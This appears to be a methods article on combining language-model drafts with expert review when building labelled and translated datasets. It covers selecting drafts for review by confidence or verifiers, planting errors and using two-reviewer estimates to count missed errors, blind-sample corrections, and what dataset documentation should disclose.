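After step 2, software compares the expert's score with the model's. If they match, the score stands. If they differ, the other expert scores the German text without seeing either number. If the two experts' scores match, that score is final, whatever the model gave. Otherwise, Clara decides. If she finds more than one score defensible, the first expert's score stands, and the dataset includes all of them.

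This rule needs the other expert. Suppose the label is simply positive or negative, each expert gets 6% of labels wrong, the model gets 2% wrong, and all their errors are independent. When one expert contradicts the model, the expert is right only about a quarter of the time. When both experts contradict it, they are right about five times in six. The advantage shrinks if both experts misread the same sarcastic sentences.

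For the 500 sentences with two translations, Clara marks the errors in each version and then picks one or combines them. If the corrected drafts contain a mistake that the blind translations don't, the team searches the other 4,500 sentences for it. In step 5, the second reader accepts the translation, makes a small correction or reports a serious problem. The second reader may not replace one good wording with another. Serious problems go back to the first expert, and then to Clara if the two can't agree. Whoever finalises the English also checks that the score still fits it, and sends any mismatch to Clara.

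The working time depends on the texts, so this is only a rough estimate. Suppose correcting a draft takes 90 seconds, translating a sentence from scratch takes 3 minutes, and scoring one takes 15 seconds. Correcting all 5,000 drafts then takes 125 hours. The first scores add about 21 hours and the 500 blind translations another 25. If the experts' first scores differ from the model's on a fifth of the sentences, the remaining scoring, second readings and Clara's decisions add roughly 24 more. If the company can't afford all of this, it should cut the blind translations to 250 before it gives up the blind scores, which take little time and cover every sentence.

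## Which drafts should an expert look at?

The phone company's two experts could look at all 5,000 of their sentences, but checking 500,000 drafts would take one person about 3,300 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work, at the 24 seconds per example that Hellwig and colleagues measured. Many projects therefore show an expert only some of the drafts, and most try to choose the ones most likely to be wrong.

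| How the team chooses | What the expert gets | What slips through |
|---|---|---|
| At random | A fair cross-section | Most errors, since most drafts go unread |
| Low confidence | Drafts to which the model gave a low probability of being right | Errors with a high stated probability |
| Disagreement | Drafts on which several models differ | Errors that the models share |
| A verifier | Drafts that a separate program scores as doubtful | Errors that the program can't detect |
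| A translation-quality score | Translations below a threshold | Fluent mistranslations with good scores |

Teams can combine these criteria. *DALL* picks items where the model is least confident and where the user's own labelling rules conflict most. It also mentions earlier work that ranks items partly by how hard they are to relabel, which makes sense if an expert can fix several easy errors in the time one hard case takes.

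The right choice also depends on what the data is for. *ACT as Human* (2025) criticizes most selection methods for aiming only at accurate labels, since more accurate labels don't always produce a better model. A team building training data may prefer that experts check unusual texts, even if the drafts for ordinary ones contain more errors.

### A verifier between the model and the expert

Wang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Human-LLM Collaborative Annotation Through Effective Verification of LLM Labels*, tested an early complete version of this arrangement. A language model labels each text and writes a reason for the label. A separate verifier model, trained to spot wrong labels, scores each label, and people relabel the texts whose labels score lowest.

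According to Megagon Labs, the research group behind the study, the verifier uses 150 measurements. Seventy describe the text, including how readable it is. Seven describe the label, including the probability the model gave it, and 73 describe the reason given for the label, including whether it is enough to support the label. The verifier identified wrong labels better than the model's own probabilities did.

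Wang and colleagues also tested what to show the people who relabel. Crowdworkers saw the text alone, the text with the model's label, or the text with the label and the model's reason for it. They were most accurate with both the label and the reason on SNLI, a dataset where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. What they saw made no significant difference on stance detection, the task of deciding what position a text takes on an issue.

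People did better the more of the model's output they saw, but only when the model was right. When it was wrong, seeing its label made them less accurate, and adding the reason made no further difference. The benefit on SNLI therefore depended partly on how many of the labels were right, and a review queue contains fewer right ones because a good verifier fills it with wrong drafts. It seems safer to have experts relabel these texts without seeing the model's label.

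A language model can also verify drafts. *AI Annotation Orchestration* (2025) compares two ways of doing this for labels on what tutors say to students. Either the same model rechecks its own label, or a different model checks the label and is shown the first model's reason for it. A persuasive reason might mislead the second model much as it can mislead a person, so a cautious team could hide the reason from the second model.

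In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) used a model to decide which translations from English sentences into logical formulas should be reviewed first. About 42% of the formulas in the two datasets, FOLIO and MALLS, were wrong. The model judged each formula right, wrong or uncertain, and wrote a replacement unless it judged the formula right. A simulated reviewer who never made mistakes then checked the uncertain formulas first, then those judged wrong, then those judged right. FOLIO reached 90% accuracy after the reviewer had checked 20% of the items, and MALLS after 5%. Reviewing the original formulas in random order would have required checking 76% of the items in either dataset to reach the same accuracy.

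Most of the improvement on MALLS came from the model's replacement formulas rather than from the order of review. A reviewer who sees 5% of a dataset can raise its accuracy by at most five percentage points, so at least 85% of the formulas must have been right before the simulated review began, compared with 58% originally. The replacements can also introduce errors. On a third dataset, which had no wrong formulas to begin with, the process lowered accuracy by up to 5%.

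The model approved formulas for about half of the data, and more than 97% of those formulas were right. Brunello and colleagues still advise testing the model on a small set of items that have already been checked before using it on new data, because the method works only if the model rarely rejects good formulas.

### Does a model's confidence predict its errors?

Selecting drafts by the model's confidence needs no extra verifier, but the team needs a way to measure that confidence. Wang's verifier used probabilities from inside the labelling model, which commercial services now seldom provide. Teams usually ask the model for its confidence instead. *Large Language Model Hacking* uses a second prompt containing the text and the model's earlier label to ask for the probability that the label is right, as a single number between 0 and 1.

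Beck reports in his dissertation that such statements of uncertainty can reduce the need for expert annotators. The evidence comes from a study by Beck, Kemeter and colleagues (2025), *Toward Integrating ChatGPT Into Satellite Image Annotation Workflows*, in which an expert, other people and an early ChatGPT model with image input classified land use in satellite photographs. The researchers then simulated sending people only the images with low certainty scores. This cut the cost of annotation by more than half with little loss of quality, as measured against the one expert. The result is promising, but classifying land use in photographs is a very different task from recognizing irony in reviews.

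For text, the best recent evidence comes from Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*. They had 19 language models label 7,977 texts across 18 tasks, such as recognising emotion, stance and politeness, and state their confidence from 0 to 100. The main measure was expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers sort the answers into groups by stated confidence and take the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of right answers. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

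ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

Here n_g is the number of answers in group g, and N is the total. If a model assigns 95% confidence to every answer but gets 80% right, its calibration error is 0.15. The table gives the median for each column across the 15 tasks in the main comparison.

| Model | Calibration error | Labels with stated confidence of 90% or more | Accuracy of those labels |
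|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.066 | 26% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.073 | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.189 | 74% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.233 | 71% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.233 | 76% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.333 | 86% | 64% |

If a team using Fable 5.1 skipped every draft with a stated confidence of 90% or more, it would save only about a fifth of the reading, but few of the skipped labels would be wrong. With Luna, the team would skip almost everything, and more than a third of the skipped labels would be wrong. These tasks are harder than scoring plain product reviews, and each text had only one accepted answer, so some labels counted as wrong may be defensible.

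A badly calibrated model can still help a team choose which drafts to review if the team reviews a fixed share of them instead of using a fixed confidence threshold. Reviewing the least confident 20% requires only that wrong drafts tend to get lower confidence scores than right ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro greatly overstates its confidence, but it scored slightly higher than Opus 5 (0.801 against 0.783) on a measure of label accuracy when a team keeps only the more confident labels. That measure also depends on the model's overall accuracy, so it doesn't show how well confidence alone ranks the drafts. Ranking is also of little use if the model gives nearly every draft the same 95% confidence.

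Confidence scores that are reliable on one task may not be reliable on another. Ibrahim and Zaki also tested Jev, a commercial "decision model" that gives a probability for each permitted label and writes no text. When it classified empathy in conversations between people supporting each other, Jev gave 78% of the items a confidence of at least 90%, but only 38% of those labels were right. Its accuracy on the whole task was 37%, so the scores were almost no help in identifying correct labels. The scores were most reliable on features of Indian English, where the researchers had expected them to be least reliable. Ibrahim and Zaki recommend checking the scores against a small set of expert labels for every new task.

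Some drafts have no confidence score. DeepSeek V3.2 gave no confidence estimate for 55% of the items. A program that sorts by confidence may put these drafts last or drop them, so the team should decide in advance to review them.

Training on unreviewed drafts can make later errors harder to find. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) trained classifiers to detect hate speech on TikTok, using either human or language-model labels. Classifiers trained on one model's labels made 11 to 30% of their errors with over 90% confidence, and for another model's labels the range was 21 to 39%. Classifiers trained on human labels were less confident on average when they were wrong. If a team uses such a classifier's confidence to choose drafts for review, the source of its training labels affects how many errors the reviewers miss.

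### When models disagree

A second model can expose an error that the first model made with high confidence. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) uses several models, each with different instructions, to label the same texts with confidence scores. If the models give high confidence to a label other than the existing one, an expert looks at the text again. The method was designed to find mistakes in existing datasets, but it works the same way on drafts.

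Choosing drafts by model disagreement fails when the models make the same mistake. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) warns that language models share training data and design, so their errors are not independent, and combining their labels as though they were independent can produce the wrong answer. Weighting votes by confidence can also let the most overconfident model dominate. If three models all translate *eventuell* ("possibly") as "eventually", they agree, and no expert sees the sentence. Disagreement is still informative. In Berzak's grammar experiment, links that only one parser had given were the most doubtful.

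Doubtful drafts can go to a second model before they go to a person. Ibrahim and Zaki kept Jev's label when its confidence was at least 80% and otherwise used one from Gemini 3.8 Flash. This method had a median accuracy of 67.4%, compared with 67.8% for Gemini alone, and cost 56% as much. A project could then send an expert the texts on which the two models disagree.

### Checking some of the translations

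A quality-estimation model can score a draft translation using only the source text and the draft, without a human translation. Draetta, Oliverio and colleagues (2026) used one in *TailNLG* to choose which translations people would check. Volunteers wrote 616 short factual texts in English, Spanish or Italian, and DeepL translated each into the other two languages. The scoring model, xCOMET, marked likely errors, and another model tried to correct them. Native speakers then rated 50 translations for each source and target language, all with scores below "good".

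The translations with poor xCOMET scores still received average accuracy ratings of 4.45 to 4.72 out of 5, and their fluency was nearly perfect. Draetta and colleagues find this reassuring, which is fair if xCOMET gives lower scores to worse translations. But if its scores have little to do with real errors, the ratings don't show that the rest are at least as good, and nobody rated any translations above the threshold to find out. The dataset also tags every text "gold" or "silver", a practice worth copying because it lets users tell which texts are machine translations that no person rewrote.

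A threshold can also flag drafts in one language more often than equally good drafts in another. Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026), in *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, had GPT-4o-mini translate questions and documents into four languages, and asked native speakers to rate a random 20% of the translations. The automatic score was highest for French, at 86.1, and lowest for Arabic, at 80.4, but the native speakers gave both languages the same average, 2.6 out of 3. The Arabic raters may have been more generous, but a single cut-off for all four languages would probably have sent far more Arabic than French translations to reviewers, with no clear benefit.

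Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, allocated reviewers' time according to how the data would be used. Native speakers reviewed the translated test questions and rewrote them where necessary. They checked a random 10% of the training data, which had 1,000 items in each of eight languages. They judged 17% of the Irish translations inaccurate, but no more than 2% in any other language.

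The sample was large enough to show that Irish was different. Random checks do this well, but they can't repair the data. If 17 of the 100 Irish items that people read were inaccurate, about 150 of the 900 that nobody read probably were too. The result also depends on what counts as wrong. Only 2% of the Tagalog translations were inaccurate, but another 39% were partly accurate.

### The errors that nobody sees

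Suppose a model writes 10,000 drafts, of which 800 are wrong, and an expert reviews the least confident 20%. If these 2,000 drafts contain 60% of the errors, the expert sees 480 wrong drafts. The other 320 stay in the dataset even if the expert never makes a mistake. The table compares this with other choices, and also includes the imperfect reviewer from earlier, who misses 30% of wrong drafts and introduces errors into 5% of correct ones.

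| Drafts reviewed | Errors left by a perfect reviewer | Errors left by the imperfect reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 at random | 640 | 780 |
| The 2,000 least confident | 320 | 540 |
| All 10,000 | 0 | 700 |

Choosing drafts by confidence clearly works better than choosing at random and, for the imperfect reviewer, better than reading everything. Only 4% of the 8,000 confident drafts are wrong, which is below this reviewer's break-even point of 6.7%, so reading them would add more errors than it removed. A reviewer who spoils only 1% of right drafts should read every draft if there is time, since that would leave about 332 errors, compared with 479 from reading only the less confident ones.

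The 320 hidden errors are also likely to resemble each other. A model may give a sarcastic "Great, it crashed again" a 5 with 98% confidence by taking the praise literally, and it will probably do the same with other sarcastic reviews. If the team improves its instructions using only the expert's corrections, it will improve them for cases where the model already had low confidence, and the sarcastic reviews will still get 5s.

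Some newer methods try to limit the total number of errors. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) proposes a way to build datasets cheaply with models, even though the models come with no guarantee of accuracy. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) presents a method for choosing which labels a person should verify, with a guarantee on errors that holds even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated. But the method counts an error whenever the model's label differs from the human one. If the reviewers tend to accept wrong drafts, the guarantee covers agreement with the reviewers, not accuracy.

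Whatever method a team uses to pick doubtful drafts, the expert also needs to check a random sample of the rest. The expert would make the same 480 corrections whether the 8,000 unread drafts contained 320 errors or 1,600. A random sample of 400 unread drafts would contain about 16 errors in the first case and about 80 in the second, so the team could easily tell the two cases apart.

The expert should label these 400 texts without seeing the drafts. The team should mix them into the queue with the doubtful ones, because an expert who knew that a text came from the "safe" pile might read it less carefully. If several of the errors turn out to be sarcastic complaints scored as praise, the team can have another model search all 8,000 for sarcasm and send what it finds to the expert, however confident the original score was.

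## How can a team measure what the reviewers missed?

In a finished dataset, a wrong draft that a reviewer approved looks like a correct one. To count such errors, a team needs information that the review didn't produce, such as errors the team planted, a second reviewer's findings, or labels from someone who never saw the drafts.

### Planting errors in the queue

Suppose the phone company slips 60 drafts that it knows are wrong into the review queue, and the reviewers correct 48 of them, a detection rate of 80%. With only 60 seeded errors, this estimate is rough. Its 95% confidence interval (the range of rates reasonably compatible with the result) runs from about 68% to 88%.

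Suppose the reviewers also corrected 400 real errors. If they caught real errors at the same 80% rate, there were 400 / 0.80 = 500 in total, and about 100 remain. Using the two ends of the interval instead of 80% gives a range of 53 to 187 remaining errors.

That range covers only the chance variation from using 60 seeded errors. The bigger risk is that the seeded errors were easier to spot than the real ones. Software engineers have known about this problem for decades. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) traces error seeding to Mills, who proposed it in 1972 for estimating how many faults remain in a program. People tend to plant errors that are simple to define, which may explain why the method has worked for errors that are easy to find and failed for difficult ones.

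The table shows how much this can matter. It splits the same 60 seeded errors and 400 corrections by difficulty.

| | Easy errors | Hard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded | 40 | 20 |
| Seeded and caught | 38 (95%) | 10 (50%) |
| Real errors corrected | 200 | 200 |
| Real errors probably missed | about 11 | about 200 |

The overall detection rate is still 80%, but about 211 errors remain instead of 100, because hard errors make up half of the real corrections and only a third of the seeded ones. The estimate for hard errors is also very uncertain. With 10 of the 20 seeded ones caught, the reviewers could have missed anywhere from about 85 to 470 real ones. A team that cares mostly about sarcasm should therefore seed mostly sarcastic reviews.

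The best seeded errors are probably mistakes the model made itself, for example in a pilot batch. If reviewers caught all of them, they will again be too easy, so it helps to include some that only blind annotation revealed. Some of the seeded errors should be omissions. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which tested AI reviewers on 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers, found that good planted errors required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. For the phone review, an omission would be a draft that labels the battery and the display but leaves out the crashes.

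To measure how often reviewers spoil correct drafts, a team needs to include drafts it knows are correct in the queue, because seeded errors can't measure this. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) includes a clean copy of each paper for this reason, and spreads the seeded errors over three other copies so that no copy has an unrealistic number of them. It also acknowledges that its mix of errors may not match what occurs naturally.

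In two experiments reported in *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) gave professional translators texts with existing error marks to review. The researchers had seeded the texts with false marks on random stretches of one or two words that none of three earlier annotators had objected to. On average, translators kept 12.8% of the false marks in Chinese–English texts and 24.8% in English–German ones. The medians were much lower, at 8.8% and 13.5%, because a few people kept many of the false marks, including one who kept 78.8%. The test used only one document per language pair, but the differences between translators suggest that each reviewer needs enough seeded errors for a separate estimate.

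Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, inserted nonsense into some translations, such as "squirrels are never" in a sentence about a meeting. Translators who worked from an AI system's error marks, which left out the nonsense, highlighted it 71% of the time, compared with 56% for those without AI marks. But translators without AI marks scored the damaged translation lower than the intact one in 86% of cases, compared with 76% for those with them. The group with AI marks therefore looks more attentive if catching an error means highlighting it, but less attentive if it means lowering the translation's score.

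Seeding can also change the behaviour it is supposed to measure. Translators accepted 84% of the AI's marks in the documents just before a nonsense passage and 73% in those just after it. If 100 of 5,000 drafts are wrong, adding 60 seeded errors raises the error rate from 2% to about 3.2%, and reviewers may become more alert than usual. The team also has to remove the seeded errors before it releases the data.

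### Comparing what two reviewers found

Another method, which needs no planted errors, comes from ecology. Petersen used it in 1896 to estimate how many fish were migrating into a Danish fjord. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) explains how it applies to any search by two people.

Suppose Anna and Ben separately review the same drafts. Anna finds 40 errors, Ben finds 30, and 24 of these are the same. Ben therefore found 24 of Anna's 40, or 60%. If he found 60% of all the errors, his 30 must be 60% of 50. As a formula:

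total ≈ (Anna's errors × Ben's errors) / errors both found = 40 × 30 / 24 = 50

Together they found 46 different errors (40 + 30 − 24), so about four are still in the data. Webster and Kemp show that the simple formula slightly underestimates when the numbers are small. Their version gives (40 − 24 + 1) × (30 − 24 + 1) / 24, or about five missed errors, with a standard deviation of 3.4.

Someone has to confirm that each reported error is an actual error. If ten of the errors that only Anna reported were matters of taste, the estimate falls from 50 to 37.5.

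The method assumes that one reviewer's success doesn't affect the other's, and that all errors are equally easy to find. Putting Anna and Ben in separate rooms satisfies the first assumption but not the second. Suppose there are 100 errors, of which 50 are plain and 50 are like "eventually", where the English reads so well that neither reviewer checks the German. Anna finds 80% of the plain errors, which is 40. Ben finds 60%, which is 30. The errors found by both make up 48% (0.80 × 0.60), which is 24. These figures are the same as those above, so the estimate is again 50, but 54 errors remain instead of four. The estimate would still be 50 if there were 500 errors that neither reviewer noticed.

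Less extreme cases also make the estimate too low. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of studies that count patients this way, explains that positive dependence between two sources causes an underestimate and recommends using at least three. In software inspection, *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) puts the minimum at four inspectors. Extra reviewers help if they notice different things, but a fourth who sees the same fluent draft will probably miss "eventually" too. Having one of the two reviewers work from the German alone would be more useful. Two reviewers of the same drafts can provide a lower bound at most, but Webster and Kemp argue that even this is better than no estimate.

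### Labelling a random sample blind

The most dependable check is to draw a random sample of finished items and have an expert label them without seeing the drafts or the finished labels. Suppose the company does this for 300 items and finds no errors in the finished labels. If 1% of the dataset were wrong, the chance of drawing only correct items would be 0.99³⁰⁰, about 5%. The company can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%.

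The shortcut is to divide three by the number of items, a rule that *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, uses the same rule for drugs with no observed side effects, but advises first asking how thoroughly anyone looked. That question matters here too, because an expert who rereads 300 approved drafts and finds no errors provides much weaker evidence than one who labelled them blind. Even an error rate just under 1% means nearly 50 errors in a dataset of 5,000 sentences.

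When a small sample contains errors, it gives only a rough estimate of the overall error rate. In *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) calculate that if 5% of a batch of 1,000 labels are wrong, a sample of 100 gives a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, and a sample of 200 gives 2.75 points. In an earlier review of annotation practice, Klie and colleagues recommend inspecting enough items for a confident estimate, which usually means at least 500.

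A team that only needs to decide whether to accept a batch can often check fewer items. In acceptance sampling, a method from manufacturing, an inspector checks items one at a time and stops as soon as the batch is clearly good or clearly bad. The 2024 study simulated this on CoNLL-2003, where 6.4% of the sentences contain an error. Under the looser of two quality standards, the inspector needed fewer than 100 sentences on average, compared with 278 for a sample of fixed size. With either method, the sample has to be random. Checking the items that a program flags as suspicious is a good way to repair data, but it gives a biased error rate.

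#### When the blind labels are uncertain too

Blind labels also contain mistakes. Suppose the finished labels are positive or negative and 2% are wrong, while an expert labeling blind gets 6% wrong, and the two kinds of mistake are unrelated. In a sample of 500, the two sets of labels will disagree on about 39 items. Anyone who treats the blind labels as the truth will report an error rate of 7.8%, almost four times the real one, because the expert checking the dataset was less accurate than the process that made it.

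An adjudicator who doesn't know where each label came from can judge the disagreements. Of the 39, about nine will be errors in the finished data and the rest will be errors by the blind expert. For translations, the adjudicator marks the errors in each version, as Clara does in the protocol for 5,000 sentences. If both sentiment labels are defensible, the disagreement doesn't count as an error, but the team should still compare how often each label occurs in the two sets. Otherwise it won't notice if reviewers shift from 2s to 3s on lukewarm reviews.

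As with two experts who review the same drafts, looking only at disagreements misses the items that both got wrong. Chew and Williams therefore also send a random share of the agreements to the adjudicator. The team might adjudicate every disagreement and one in ten agreements, and count each error among the agreements ten times. The method requires the team to choose these probabilities in advance and to make none of them zero.

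The method uses both adjudicated and unadjudicated labels. It estimates from the adjudicated cases how reliable the other labels are, then corrects for the remaining error. In simulations and on a set of Wikipedia comments, this gave estimates with 10 to 17% less error than using the adjudicated labels alone, provided the ordinary human labels contained useful information. The method can't correct for the adjudicator's own mistakes.

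### Correcting a total

A blind sample can also correct a finding, in the way described earlier for a model's own labels. Suppose 42% of the company's verified labels are positive. In the sample, 41% of the verified labels are positive but only 35% of the blind ones. The reviewers seem to have accepted too many positive drafts, by about six percentage points, so the corrected figure is

42% + (35% − 41%) = 36%

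The corrected figure is more precise than the 35% the company could have reported from the blind sample alone. Suppose the sample has 500 items, and the verified and blind labels differ on 10% of them (8% where only the verified label is positive and 2% where only the blind label is). The margin of error is then about 2.7 points for the corrected figure and 4.2 points for the blind sample alone. A blind sample alone would need nearly 1,200 items to match the corrected figure's precision.

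*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) develops this idea into a general method for averages, quantiles and regression coefficients. Its confidence intervals are valid without any assumptions about the model that supplied the labels, though a bad model makes them wider. The same holds when a model and a reviewer produce those labels together, as they do here.

A later version, which *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) sets out, adds a weight, λ, for how much to rely on the cheap labels:

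estimate = λ × (cheap average outside the sample) + (blind average in the sample) − λ × (cheap average in the sample)

With λ at 1, this is the calculation above, treating 42% as the share outside the sample. With λ at 0, the calculation ignores the verified labels and gives 35%. With λ at 0.5, it gives 21 + 35 − 20.5 = 35.5%. All three estimates are unbiased if λ is fixed beforehand, and a suitable choice of λ guarantees an estimate at least as precise as one from the blind sample alone. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with software for planning a study with this method.

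Design-based supervised learning makes the correction item by item. For each text it starts from a predicted label. If the text is in the expert's sample, it adds the prediction's error, divided by the probability that the text would be sampled:

corrected value = prediction + (expert's label − prediction) / sampling probability

Suppose a model gives a review a 0.8 probability of being positive, the expert labels it negative (0), and the review had a one-in-ten chance of being in the sample. Its corrected value is 0.8 + (0 − 0.8) / 0.1, or −7.2. That makes no sense as a label for one review, but it also represents about nine similar reviews that nobody checked, and the average over the whole dataset is right. Because the formula uses each review's own probability of being sampled, the company can sample sarcastic reviews more heavily without biasing the result. It can then use the corrected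 values in an ordinary regression, for example of satisfaction on customers' age. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* tested the method on 18 tasks with labels from language models. Bias was low, and the confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should.

Both methods correct the finding but leave the labels unchanged. The company now knows that about 36% of reviews are positive, but not which labels are wrong, so a model trained on the dataset would still learn from the errors. A correction for the whole dataset also doesn't apply to each part of it. If the company wants separate figures for ten phone models and has 50 blind labels for each, each figure has a margin of error of nearly nine percentage points.

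### Can a model replace the blind expert?

Blind labels take a lot of expert time, so a team may want to know whether a model could supply them instead. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a test for this that needs at least three human annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

The test leaves out one annotator at a time and compares, for each item, how well the model and that annotator match the remaining annotators. If Anna and Ben score a review 2, Clara scores it 3 and the model scores it 2, the model beats Clara on that item because it matches both of the others and she matches neither. A tie counts for both sides. A statistical test is then used to check whether the model has done well enough against the left-out annotator across all the items. The model passes overall if it succeeds against at least half of the annotators.

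"Well enough" includes an allowance for the model being cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowdworkers. With 100 items and an allowance of 0.2, a model that beats an expert on 10 items and loses on 15 would still succeed against that expert. A model that passes is therefore an acceptable substitute given its lower cost, but it may not be as good. The allowance is largest for experts because their time costs the most, though a team that hired experts because mistakes are expensive may prefer a smaller one.

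In the original experiments, nine of the ten datasets had at least one model that passed with at least one prompting method. All six models passed when scoring restaurant reviews from 1 to 5, where the annotators were crowdworkers. Those models date from 2024 or earlier. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removed the requirement that the same people label every item. It takes at least three human labels per item, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether agreement falls by more than a small margin. If the humans' agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, and the default setting allows disagreement to grow by a tenth, to 0.44. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 35% of the combinations tested, or 47% when each used its best prompt. Whether they passed depended mainly on the task, so a team can't rely on a result from someone else's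 data.

Both tests give meaningless results if the annotators saw the model's drafts. Suppose the model scores a sarcastic complaint 5. Anna and Ben accept the draft, and Clara correctly changes it to 1. When the test leaves out Clara, the model matches both Anna and Ben and she matches neither, so the model wins. When it leaves out Anna, she and the model both match Ben but not Clara, so they tie, and the same happens with Ben. The model never loses, even though its score is wrong, and it beats only Clara, who caught the mistake.

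Calderon and colleagues warn that a team could also get a model through the test by comparing it with weak annotators, so they ask researchers to report how well the annotators agree. This precaution fails when the annotators work from the same drafts, because the drafts raise their agreement. Even if the annotators label without seeing the drafts, a model that passes can make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the drafts, so it isn't a safe replacement for the expert in an audit.

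In a variant for teams with only one expert, the team recruits several less qualified people and tests whether the model matches the expert's blind labels better than those recruits do. The result depends heavily on whom the team recruits.

### What can logs show?

Annotation software can record how many drafts each reviewer accepts unchanged, how much they edit and how long they spend on each item. These records take almost no effort to collect and cover every item, so they help a team decide which work to check. If the software assigns 500 drafts at random to each reviewer, and one accepts 99% while the others accept about 90%, the difference isn't chance, and someone should check that person's work blind. A reviewer who approves a long translation in two seconds can't have compared it with the German.

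Beyond that, the records are hard to interpret. In the experiment by Riley and colleagues, translators kept 81 to 83% of their own earlier error marks, 62 to 67% of a colleague's and 48% of an automatic system's, without being told whose they were. This sensible pattern suggests that they were reading the marks. But one translator was keeping most of the false marks, and the researchers could tell only because they had planted them. On ordinary drafts, a high acceptance rate could equally have meant that the drafts were good.

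Zouhar and colleagues found that translators made about as many edits at the end of the task as at the beginning. This is reasonable evidence that the translators didn't become more complacent. But they could have been complacent from the start, so the researchers also planted errors. Edit size has a similar weakness, as the heavily rewritten French texts and barely edited Kazakh texts showed.

The time reviewers spend is a little more useful. According to *Generalizable Error Modeling for Human Data Annotation* (2023), time on task and an annotator's past performance can help predict errors in many kinds of labelling. But people checking emissions tables spent almost the same time on right and wrong figures, and a long pause may only mean that the reviewer was interrupted.

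The most informative thing to log is the reviewer's answer before seeing the draft. If Anna first gives a review a 2, then sees the model's 3 and changes her answer to match, the log shows that she switched, and an adjudicator can judge whether the change was an improvement. If logging starts when the draft appears, the log contains only the 3, and the team can't tell that she changed her answer.

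### What should the documentation disclose?

People who use a dataset often can't tell how it was made. In *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025), annotators recorded how published papers had built their datasets. The researchers rechecked 100 of these records after quality control and found that 26% were still wrong, in many cases because the annotator had mistaken human-written annotations for model-generated ones. The paper recommends that authors describe their annotations more clearly.

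Klie and colleagues want dataset papers to report who the annotators were, how many people labelled and checked the data, how well they agreed, how the team settled disagreements and what error rate it found. They also suggest publishing each person's labels along with the final ones. When a model wrote the drafts, users need to know more:

- which model and version wrote the drafts, with what instructions
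- what reviewers saw, including any confidence scores, reasons or preselected labels
- which items a person read, how the team chose them, and which labels are unreviewed drafts
- the raw draft, any answer given before seeing it, and the final version of each item
- agreement between annotators, with separate figures for blind work and for reviews of shared drafts
- how many errors the team planted, of what kinds, and how many each reviewer caught
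- the size of the blind sample, each item's chance of being in it, who adjudicated, and the error rate with its margin
- texts that the model refused to process or that the team dropped

A team can record most of this in a few extra columns. For the phone review, the columns would show the draft score of 4, the reviewer's score of 3 and, if the review was in the blind sample, another expert's score of 2. If the team kept only the final 3, nobody could tell that the model had influenced it.
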